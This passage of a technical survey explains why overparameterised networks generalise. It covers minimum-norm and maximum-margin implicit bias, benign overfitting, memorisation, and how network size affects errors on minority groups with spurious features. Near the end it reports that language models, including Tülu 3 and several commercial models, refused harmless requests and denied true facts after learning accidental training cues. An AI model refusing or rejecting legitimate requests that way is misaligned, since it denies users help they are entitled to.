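Contamination is one explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, which suggests that many of the problems were in its training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated calculations that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards then produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains. Other researchers attribute the effect to a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing behaviours, or to the strength of the starting model, since some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Probe with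 Participation Trophies* (2026) examines the role of the starting model using questions made of random tokens. The outcome of random-reward training differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem accompanied the tokens. On this account, the instruction elicits useful behaviour the model is already capable of, and random updates sometimes reinforce it.

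## Which of the many fitted solutions training picks

A network that can memorise random labels can also fit the true training labels in ways that fail on new data. One can easily produce such a solution by training the network on both the training images with their true labels and the test images with random labels. The network will then have almost no error on the training set but do no better than guessing at the true labels of the test set. Ordinary training does not reach solutions like this. Linear models are useful for studying why, because one can work out exactly which solution gradient descent reaches.

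### The minimum-norm solution

A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . With squared error as the loss and more weights than training examples, infinitely many choices of weights usually fit the labels exactly. Zhang and colleagues point out that the curvature of the loss is the same at all of these solutions, so the popular idea that good solutions lie where the loss surface is flat cannot be used to tell the good ones from the bad.

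They looked instead at the path that training takes. A step of stochastic gradient descent on example i replaces the weights w with

w − η·e·xᵢ

where η is the step size and e is proportional to the current error on that example. Each step therefore adds some multiple of a training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training inputs:

w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

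In mathematical terms, w stays in the span of the data. Only one solution in the span fits the labels.

Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, with input (2, 1) and label 5. The weights fit the example whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 5, so the solutions form a line. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only reach multiples of (2, 1). The weights α(2, 1) give a prediction of 5α, so training stops at α = 1, with weights (2, 1). The weights (0, 5) also fit the example, but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them. For the new input (0, 1), the two solutions predict 1 and 5.

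The solution in the span is also the one with the smallest norm. Any other solution has the form w + v, where v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input, since otherwise it would change a prediction that is already right. Because w is a sum of training inputs, v is perpendicular to w as well, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

In the example, (0, 5) is the sum of (2, 1) and v = (−2, 4), and their squared norms satisfy 25 = 5 + 20. Gradient descent leaves out v because adding it does not change the fit to the training data.

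As the strength λ of an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the penalised solution also approaches the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent from zero reaches that solution without a penalty, which makes this the standard example of implicit regularisation. But Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning* that gradient descent from other weights converges to the solution closest to where it started. From (1, −2), for instance, it reaches (3, −1), whose squared norm is 10.

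The solution that training picks also depends on how the weights are parameterised. Suppose that each weight is the square of a parameter, wᵢ = uᵢ², and that training adjusts the uᵢ in tiny steps from values close to zero. Gradient descent then tends towards the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of weights, which in the example is (2.5, 0). The data and the algorithm are unchanged, but the second input now has no effect on the model's output. A deep network combines its weights in far more complicated ways, so the minimum-norm result does not automatically apply to it.

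### Fitting MNIST and CIFAR10 exactly with kernels

Substituting the weighted sum into the requirement that the model fit every label gives n equations for the n unknown coefficients:

Σⱼ αⱼ (xⱼ·xᵢ) = yᵢ, for every i

The inputs appear only in dot products, which measure how similar two inputs are. A kernel method replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, such as the Gaussian kernel, which falls towards zero as the distance between two images grows. This replacement amounts to fitting a linear model to a much larger set of features without computing them.

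Zhang and colleagues solved these equations for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR10. On MNIST this took less than three minutes on a workstation. All the models in the table fit their training labels exactly, except those listed with an L2 penalty.

| Dataset | Preprocessing | Test error | Effect of an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 1.2% | No improvement |
| MNIST | Gabor wavelets | 0.6% | No improvement |
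| CIFAR10 | None | 46% | Not reported |
| CIFAR10 | 32,000 random convolutional filters | 17% | Error falls to 15% |

Without preprocessing, the CIFAR10 kernel model did about as well as the unregularised MLPs. With the random filters, it came within three percentage points of the unregularised Inception network. Exact fitting without explicit regularisation can therefore work well outside deep learning too.

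Wavelets, which pick out edges and strokes at different angles and scales, halved the error on MNIST but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. If good predictions came from a small norm, the error should have gone up. Zhang and colleagues concluded that minimum norm "is not predictive of generalization performance".

The comparison is weak because the two norms belong to different sets of features. Multiplying every input by ten would divide a linear model's minimum norm by ten without changing its predictions. The minimum-norm solution could therefore still be a good choice once the features are fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that solutions built to fail, such as one forced to fit random labels on the test data, have much larger norms than the minimum. But a small norm cannot explain why wavelets work better than pixels, or convolutional networks better than MLPs. On CIFAR10,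 the choice of features made a difference of 29 points.

### Classification and the maximum margin

With the losses that classifiers normally use, training has no minimum-norm solution to converge to. For a linear classifier with weights w and an example x with label y = ±1, the score y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right, then doubling that classifier's weights doubles every score and lowers the loss. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction still converges, and the predicted labels depend only on that direction.

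Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it tends towards the maximum-margin classifier. The margin is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training example. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + a remainder that grows far more slowly

where ŵ is the vector with the smallest norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1. An example's distance from the boundary is its score divided by ‖w‖. When the lowest score is 1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, so the smallest norm gives the largest margin. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, maximum margin plays the same role here as minimum norm does in linear regression.

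The proof depends on how quickly the loss shrinks. For large scores, an example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−score). If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the one with the lower score pulls about 150 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually, the combined pull of only the examples nearest the boundary determines the direction of w.

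One of Soudry and colleagues' datasets has the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and their mirror images, (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), in the other, along with points further from the boundary. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate can separate these four points, but it needs weights of (2, 0) to give each a score of at least 1 for its correct class, so its margin is 0.5. The weights (0.5, 0.5) also reach that score, with a margin of 1.41, and gradient descent tends towards the direction of these weights.

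Unlike in regression, the starting point makes no difference in the end, because the growing weights swamp it. But convergence is extremely slow. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the distance from the final direction typically falls only in proportion to 1/ln t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues observed similarly slow changes in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 without regularisation:

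| Passes through the data | Norm of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The error on validation images fell while the loss on them more than doubled. Larger weights make the network more confident about every image, including those it misclassifies, and the logistic loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

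The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects this result to test error through margin bounds, which guarantee a low error when the margin is large enough. However, the theorem applies to any separable labels, including random ones. It shows that gradient descent finds the largest margin available, but the size of that margin depends on the data.

The result also depends on the training algorithm. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, converged to a classifier other than the maximum-margin one. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that losses with heavier tails, which shrink too slowly as the score grows, do not lead to the maximum margin either. For deep networks, the original proof covers only special cases, such as training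 a single layer after the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off.

### When fitting noise is harmless

If the labels contain no errors and the true rule is simple, classical theory can explain good predictions. The simplest model that fits the data is then at least as simple as the true rule, and its prediction error shrinks as the data grow. Good predictions are harder to explain when the labels are noisy, because a model that fits the labels exactly must also reproduce the errors.

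*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy training data exactly without harming its predictions. This depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the input numbers, and it is strong if its value varies a lot from one input to another and weak if it hardly varies.

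Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the inputs have 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001. A typical input has a value of only about 0.01 in each weak direction, but its weak values together act almost like a fingerprint, because those of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. If one training label is too high by 1, the model can add a small multiple of that input's fingerprint to its weights, which raises the prediction for that input by 1. For a new input, the 100,000 tiny contributions mostly cancel, and the prediction typically changes by about 0.003.

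All 1,000 labels contain errors, and their effects add up. Apart from constant factors, the extra squared error that noise causes on new inputs is

noise variance × (k/n + n/R)

where n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones. R equals the actual number when all the weak directions have the same variance, and is lower when a few of them dominate. In the example, the bracket is 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02, so the model fits all the noise and its predictions hardly suffer.

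Overfitting is benign in this way only if there are few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and far more weak directions than examples. The weak directions must also be small enough in total. Otherwise the minimum-norm solution also uses them to fit part of the true relationship, which it should have learned through the strong directions.

These conditions fail if there are as many directions as examples and all are equally strong. There are then no extra weak directions to spread the noise across, and the extra error does not shrink however large the dataset is. The conditions also fail if the variances fall off exponentially from one direction to the next, because too few weak directions have enough variance for the noise to spread across them. Adding a little independent variation to every input number can fix this if there are many more input numbers than examples.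 With infinitely many directions and fixed variances, overfitting is benign only if the variances decline at almost exactly one rate, barely fast enough for their sum to be finite.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe the fitted function as a simple component that predicts well plus a "spiky" one that fits the noise, and they conjecture that deep networks work similarly. The theorem does not prove this conjecture. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but even then they violate the theorem's assumption that the inputs vary independently in different directions.

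### Regular patterns before noise

Deep networks do at least fit the two components in the expected order. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 with 20% to 80% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked while training accuracy was still low, then declined as the networks fitted the noise. The networks had first learned what the correctly labelled images had in common.

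The predictions also became less stable at that point. The researchers measured the share of validation images for which a change of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, could alter the predicted class. This share rose steeply as the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise, which suggests their decision boundaries had become more complex.

In another experiment, an MLP was trained for a single pass through the data, 100 times from different starting weights. With real data, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run, and others were nearly always misclassified. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. If a network memorised examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so the large differences with real data are evidence that networks do not learn it that way.

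For linear models, the order follows from the same distinction between strong and weak directions. If the loss is half the mean squared error, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining error in a direction of variance λ by 1 − ηλ. When η is 0.1, 50 steps reduce the error to 0.5% of its original size in a direction of variance 1, but only to 95% in a direction of variance 0.01. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites a similar result for deep linear networks, which learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late. It also notes that Arpit and colleagues had no rigorous explanation for what they saw in ordinary networks.

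Arpit and colleagues disagreed with the original paper about explicit regularisation. They trained networks on real and random labels, using several regularisers at many strengths. Dropout, especially combined with training on images slightly altered to fool the network, lowered training accuracy on random labels the most without reducing validation accuracy on real ones. The right amount of dropout can therefore selectively limit memorisation, but they describe it mainly as slowing memorisation, so longer training might undo some of the effect.

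### Does a preference for simplicity explain the puzzle?

Gradient descent may not be the main reason networks reach good solutions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, so even weights chosen at random tend to give one. Wilson (2025) cites an experiment in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* in which researchers drew random weights until they found some that fitted the training data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Drawing weights at random is practical only for small problems, but on those problems good predictions did not depend on the path that training took.

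Minimum norm, maximum margin and a bias towards simple functions all suggest that, of the models that fit the data, training finds a simple one, and that simple models predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute the step from simplicity to good prediction. They argue that in the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, and a theorem connects it to a small generalisation gap. The theorem does not assume that the world is simple, and it would also hold for a small class of very complicated models. The newer explanations call an individual model simple because it has a small norm or a short description, which depends on the choice of features or of the language for the description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good predictions. They conclude that the newer explanations rely on the word "simplicity"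 where the classical theory had a proof.

The strongest objection is that such a theorem has existed for decades. The compression bound applies to individual models and depends on the length of a trained network's description. Wilson argues that such bounds explain benign overfitting and, unlike the classical capacity measures, give different results for true and random labels. They can also be fairly tight. Wilson cites one that puts the test error of a CIFAR10 network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

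Wilson also reproduces the puzzle with a polynomial of degree 150, using a penalty that is heavier on the coefficients of higher powers of x. The model fits linear data with a straight line, uses higher powers only where the data require them, and can still fit pure noise. On this view, a model class can be as flexible as one likes, provided that something favours its simpler members.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that a compression bound is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand. Whether they do depends on the problem, so the explanation still needs an assumption about the data. They are right, but they concede that a theorem about individual models exists. The contrast with classical theory is also weaker than they suggest, because classical theory needs a fact about the data too. It can guarantee a small gap between training and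 test error for models in a simple class, but not that any of those models will fit the data. We still lack an explanation of why photographs and their labels allow a network that is both accurate and compressible, and why training finds it.

Which solution training picks may depend on the kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a proposal that natural images have a statistical structure that deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite evidence that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

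These guarantees concern average error, even where the bias suits the data. If a network classified the Waterbirds images by background alone, an error bound just above 5% could be correct even though the network got every waterbird on land wrong.

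## Network size and errors on minority groups

Average test error usually keeps falling as a network grows past the point of zero training error. Error on minority groups may also fall, or it may rise if the larger network relies on the spurious feature and uses its extra capacity to memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues observed a rise in 2020, but most later studies found that larger networks did not increase minority-group error and sometimes reduced it. However, the studies differed in their training objectives and in how they enlarged their networks.

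### Larger networks with reweighted training

The 2020 experiments used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ)) / p(gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the group of example i and p(gᵢ) is that group's share. Every group then has the same total weight. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

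For CelebA, the researchers trained ResNet10, a small convolutional network, at widths from 1 to 96, where width controls how many features each layer computes. The narrowest network could not fit all its training data. Its worst-group error was 12.4% on training images and 25.6% on test images. As the width increased, training error fell to zero, but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. A rise of 35 points is far too large to be chance, even with only 180 blond men in the test set.

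For Waterbirds, the researchers used a simpler model. A pretrained ResNet-18 with fixed weights converted each image into a list of numbers x. The model then computed m random features of the form max(⟨wⱼ, x⟩, 0), where each wⱼ is a random direction, and fitted an unregularised logistic regression to them, so training adjusted only the weight on each feature. They varied m from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features whose worst-group training error was 17.7%. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

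Average test error fell as models grew on both CelebA and Waterbirds. In the large models, test error was highest for the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Yet these models classified every training example in those groups correctly.

A lack of capacity cannot explain this, because a large network could follow the same rule as the small one and memorise the training examples that the rule gets wrong. It would then have zero training error and should still do reasonably well on new examples from the minority groups, but training reached a different solution.

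### A simulation with a known spurious feature

Groups of photographs can differ in many ways besides the background or the person's gender. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also generated artificial data in which only the relationship between the label and the spurious attribute differs between groups. The label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1, and they agree in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. Each input has 200 numbers:

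100 core numbers, each equal to y + noise with variance 100

100 spurious numbers, each equal to a + noise with variance 1

A single core number carries very little information about the label, but the average of all 100 has a noise variance of 1, and its sign matches the label 84% of the time. The average of the spurious numbers has a noise variance of 0.01, so its sign practically always matches the attribute. A classifier that used only the core numbers could be right 84% of the time in every group, while one that used only the spurious numbers would be right 90% of the time overall but wrong on every minority example.

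The model was again a reweighted logistic regression on random features. A model too small to fit all the training data had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. The large models were very accurate on the majority groups and had lower average error than the small ones. Their predictions did not follow the spurious numbers completely, since minority error would then have been 100%.

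The researchers then changed one property of the data at a time:

- They removed the signal from the spurious numbers, leaving only noise centred on zero. A large model then had the lowest worst-group error.
- They made all the groups the same size. Large models then did better on the worst group than every small one.
- They made the spurious numbers noisier and left the core numbers unchanged. Small models did better on the worst group only when the spurious numbers were at least as informative as the core ones, meaning that their noise variance was no more than 100.

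These controls are good evidence that the spurious feature caused the harm, because the type of model and the training objective stayed the same while the effect of size reversed. The simulation is less informative about networks that learn their own features, since its random features were fixed before training. It also makes the two attributes equally simple to compute, so they differ only in noise, but recognising a bird may be more complicated than recognising water.

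### The same models without reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments with ERM. The table compares worst-group test errors.

| Dataset | Reweighted: best small model | Reweighted: zero training error | ERM: all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | About 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% | Over 48% |

With ERM, small and large models both did badly on minority groups. Reweighting helped the small models a great deal and the large ones little or not at all, so greater size removed most or all of its benefit. The experiments do not show that a larger network relies more on spurious features under ERM, although the paper's title, "An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations", could give that impression.

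With ERM, average error was lowest for very large models, so it did not reveal the problem. It was 4.6% on CelebA at width 96, 4.2% on Waterbirds with 6,000 random features and 9.0% in the simulation with 9,000. The last figure is close to the 10% error of a classifier that uses only the spurious numbers.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ERM in more detail. They first repeated the 2020 set-up without reweighting and again found worst-group errors of around 50% for large models on Waterbirds and CelebA. They then varied the number of layers or the width of several families of image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and the language model BERT, starting some networks from random weights and others from weights pretrained on a larger dataset. They trained the networks until they had fitted all or nearly all the training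 data. They also added a CelebA task in which the label is whether a person wears lipstick, rather than hair colour, and the spurious attribute is earrings.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Both CelebA tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Worst-group error falls with size | Worst-group error falls with size | Little change |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

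On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Pham and colleagues advise using larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown.

This advice is sensible, but most of the problem remains after the improvement. They report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% in the 2019 experiments for group DRO, which needs group labels. Their comparison also cannot separate two effects of size, because a deeper pretrained ResNet can memorise more and has also learned better features from its pretraining data. The networks trained from random weights test capacity more cleanly, and size made little difference to them. All the networks in a series used the same learning rate and weight decay, so some of the differences between sizes could reflect how well these settings suited each network.

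### When theory predicts help or harm

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed ERM mathematically. In their model, inputs from the majority and the minority look the same, but their targets follow different rules:

majority: y = β₁·x + noise

minority: y = β₀·x + noise

The model being trained has no access to the group, so it cannot follow both rules at once. Maity and colleagues consider this the worst case for the minority, because in real data a large model might infer the group from the inputs. They studied regression on random features, using the minimum-norm solution once there are more features than examples. In the limit of many inputs, examples and features, they derived a formula for the squared error on the minority. Past interpolation, this error fell or stayed level as the number of features grew, whatever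 the size of the majority and the angle between β₁ and β₀.

The result does not hold for every model. In a linear model without random features, overparameterisation worsened predictions for the minority when the noise was low. For classification, Maity and colleagues ran simulations but did not prove a theorem. Larger random-feature models always had lower error on the majority. Their error on the minority fell with size if the angle between β₁ and β₀ was acute and rose if it was obtuse.

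For example, let β₁ = (1, 0.5) and β₀ = (1, −0.5). The first input affects both groups in the same way, like a core feature, and the second affects them in opposite ways, like a spurious one. The product β₁·β₀ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is positive, so the angle is acute (about 53°). If the second coefficients are 2 and −2 instead, the product is 1 − 4 = −3 and the angle is obtuse (about 127°). In examples like this, increasing model size helps if the shared part of the rule is stronger than the part that reverses. The 2020 simulation had a similar threshold, since small models did better only when the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core one.

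In the 2020 simulation and in Waterbirds, however, a single rule based on the core feature works for both groups, whereas Maity and colleagues assume that no such rule exists. Their classification result still shows that size can do harm under ERM. Pham and colleagues' finding that size does not hurt therefore applies only to the datasets and networks they tested, and other data could give a different result.

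Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, explain why very large models trained by ERM can keep relying on a spurious feature. They assume that the target depends only on the core part of the input, with which the spurious part is correlated. Linear regression with more examples than inputs and no penalty learns no spurious relationship on average. An L2 penalty changes this, because it favours spreading the weight over correlated inputs. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a random-feature model with far more features than examples makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

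(D/n)·r + (D/(p·μ²))·λ

where D is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the number of random features and λ the penalty actually used. The constants r and μ² depend on the function that each random feature applies: μ² measures its linear part, and r the size of its non-linear part relative to the linear one.

When λ is zero, the first term remains, so the model behaves as if it had a penalty and learns the spurious relationship. In one simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, this built-in penalty was about 0.05 and the model clearly used the spurious feature. With a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model hardly used the feature. The first term does not contain p, so once the model is very wide, adding more features makes almost no difference. This matches the flat results that Pham and colleagues found for networks trained from random weights,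 though a random-feature model is much simpler than those networks.

### Which results conflict

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks had higher worst-group error when trained with reweighting, while Pham and colleagues found no such harm from size with ERM. These findings are compatible because they concern different training methods. Both groups also tested ERM with the 2020 models, and both found high worst-group error in large models.

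Pretraining accounts for some of the remaining difference, but the Waterbirds models of 2020 also used features from a pretrained network, and the larger ones still made more errors on minority groups. Enlarging those models added random combinations of the same pretrained features, which made memorisation easier without providing new information about birds. Moving from 18 to 152 layers in a pretrained ResNet replaces the features themselves, and the better features may make birds easier to recognise on any background.

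LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained BERT and ConvNeXt-V2 (an image network) at sizes from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They tested the networks with and without class balancing, which requires only the labels and not the groups. On CelebA, for example, this means using equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, whatever their gender.

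With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 percentage points among networks that interpolated the training data and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, accuracy stayed about the same or fell as networks grew. The methods that worked best discarded some examples from the larger class. Giving the smaller class more weight could make worst-group accuracy collapse during long training runs, consistent with the failure of reweighting in 2020.

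Past the interpolation point, worst-group accuracy continued to rise on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell slightly on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions a demographic group. LaBonte and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also reran Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with class balancing. Increasing network size then helped much more on Waterbirds, while on CelebA accuracy rose at every size and the trend did not change.

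The 2020 experiments gave every group equal weight, so a lack of balancing cannot be the reason that large networks did badly in them. LaBonte and colleagues mistakenly describe those experiments as ordinary training on imbalanced classes.

Results on CelebA still conflict. The ResNet10 networks of 2020 got worse on the smallest group as they grew, while the ConvNeXt-V2 networks continued to improve past interpolation. The two experiments differ in balancing method, starting weights and architecture, so comparing them cannot show which of the three matters. LaBonte and colleagues varied the balancing within the same pretrained networks, and Pham and colleagues varied the starting weights within the same architectures, but neither study included the group weighting used in 2020. Pretraining is a plausible cause of the improvement, because a network that can already recognise hair colour needs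 to memorise fewer blond men. But the pretrained ResNets did not improve in this way on CelebA, so pretraining alone is probably not enough.

### Size and spurious cues in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pairs of images and captions. They can classify an image without further training by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". Models used this way have not been fitted to the benchmark's training set, with or without group weights. If larger models did worse on minority groups, the cause would have to differ from the one in the 2020 experiments.

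Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains composite pictures of city and country cars. Its two spurious attributes are the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in size came with higher accuracy. The last row compares models that differ in size but have the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size.

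| Measure | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a smaller to a larger matched model, in percentage points | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |

On CelebA, larger models tended to perform better, but the matched comparisons show no gain from size itself. Larger models are often trained on more or better data, which could explain the correlation.

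The drop of 4.22 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence of harm. It is the average of 26 comparisons, 12 positive and 13 negative, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of about 24 points. Many of the comparisons also share a model, since they include every pair of sizes within 11 matched sets. Size had no consistent effect. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then 50.4% as the models grew, and in another it went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. When Sarridis and colleagues used a different set of text descriptions, the correlation on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still low.

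The results behind the average differed between kinds of images. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the object matched the car, but 0.16 when both pointed to the wrong answer. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models were thus more accurate mainly when the context helped, while models with more training data were also more accurate when it was misleading.

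Data quality may also matter. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two sets of models also differ in architecture.

Scale looks more helpful in other tests. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers were generally less vulnerable to spurious features, and that pretraining on larger datasets helped. In *From What to How* (2025), larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at distinguishing real images of a class from distractors that contain only something associated with it. This test is easier than the UrbanCars one, because a model passes if it ranks the real images above the distractors, even if a misleading background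 would make it mislabel a car.

Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on real images involving 124 spurious patterns. The best accuracy was 37.9%, about three points below random guessing. Two models reached it, with 11 billion and 32 billion parameters. A 90-billion-parameter version of the 11-billion-parameter model scored lower.

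### Size and spurious cues in language models

The evidence on size in language models comes mostly from fine-tuning. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious patterns in 10% or 90% of the fine-tuning examples for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, for instance, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date, and in another the answers to maths problems were all between 1 and 5. They suggest that larger models may be more robust overall, but call the evidence inconclusive. Performance depended strongly on the task and the fine-tuning method, and smaller models did slightly better on some instruction-following tasks.

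Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied cues that developers had put into the data by accident. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open language model, contain about 250 questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the premise. The model also learned to reject true premises in questions of the same format. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had. Murray and colleagues also found misplaced responses, including refusals of harmless requests, in the commercial models Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. These models differ in much besides size, so the comparison cannot show whether larger models pick up fewer accidental cues.

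None of this evidence shows the steady harm from size seen in the 2020 experiments, but it is too limited to establish that size helps. Changing the training data had a clearer effect. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer of the false-premise questions, or with added questions about real inventions with correct answers, it rejected true facts less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

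## Why fitting everything can favour the spurious feature

The large reweighted models of 2020 classified every minority training example correctly but did badly on new minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesised that training tends to find the solution with zero training error that memorises the fewest examples. They proved a version of this for a linear model whose spurious feature is less noisy than its core feature. In photographs, however, the bird predicts its label with little noise, so networks may rely on the background for another reason, such as its simplicity.

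### A linear model that can memorise

A model that uses only the spurious feature must memorise the minority examples, while a model that uses only the core feature must memorise the examples whose core feature is so noisy that it points to the wrong label, whatever their group. If both features are equally easy to learn, the models differ mainly in how many examples they have to memorise.

To define memorisation exactly, Sagawa and colleagues gave each input one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1:

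core feature = y + noise with variance c

spurious feature = a + noise with variance s

each noise feature = noise with variance v/N

The noise features contain no information about the label, but when N is very large they identify each example, as the weak directions do in benign overfitting. An example's noise values form a vector with a squared length of about v, and this vector is almost perpendicular to those of other examples. Adding α times this vector to the weights changes that example's score by about αv and hardly affects any other. An example counts as memorised if the size of α exceeds a fixed multiple of 1/v.

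Increasing N therefore makes memorisation easier without giving the model better features. With N = 0, the model cannot memorise anything.

### Counting the examples

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 100 of them in the minority groups, and the spurious feature has no noise. A model that uses only the spurious feature gets the 900 majority examples right and has to memorise the other 100. If the core feature has a noise variance of 1, its sign is wrong for 15.9% of all examples, so a model that uses only the core feature has to memorise about 159, which is about 59 more than the model that uses the spurious feature.

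With 300 minority examples, a model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise 300 examples, while one that uses the core feature still has to memorise about 159, so using the core feature requires less memorisation. The hypothesis therefore fits the 2020 simulation, in which large models stopped doing worse on minority groups once all the groups were the same size.

This count includes only examples whose core feature has the wrong sign, but the proof requires every training example to have a score of at least 1. A model must therefore also raise the scores of examples that it already classifies correctly but by too small a margin.

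### From counts to weights

When a linear model is trained on separable data, its weights tend towards the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. This holds with or without group weights. Sagawa and colleagues connected this preference to memorisation by calculating how large the weights must be for each feature. Raising one example's score by b through its noise vector requires a coefficient of α = b/v on that vector, which adds about b²/v to the squared norm of the weights.

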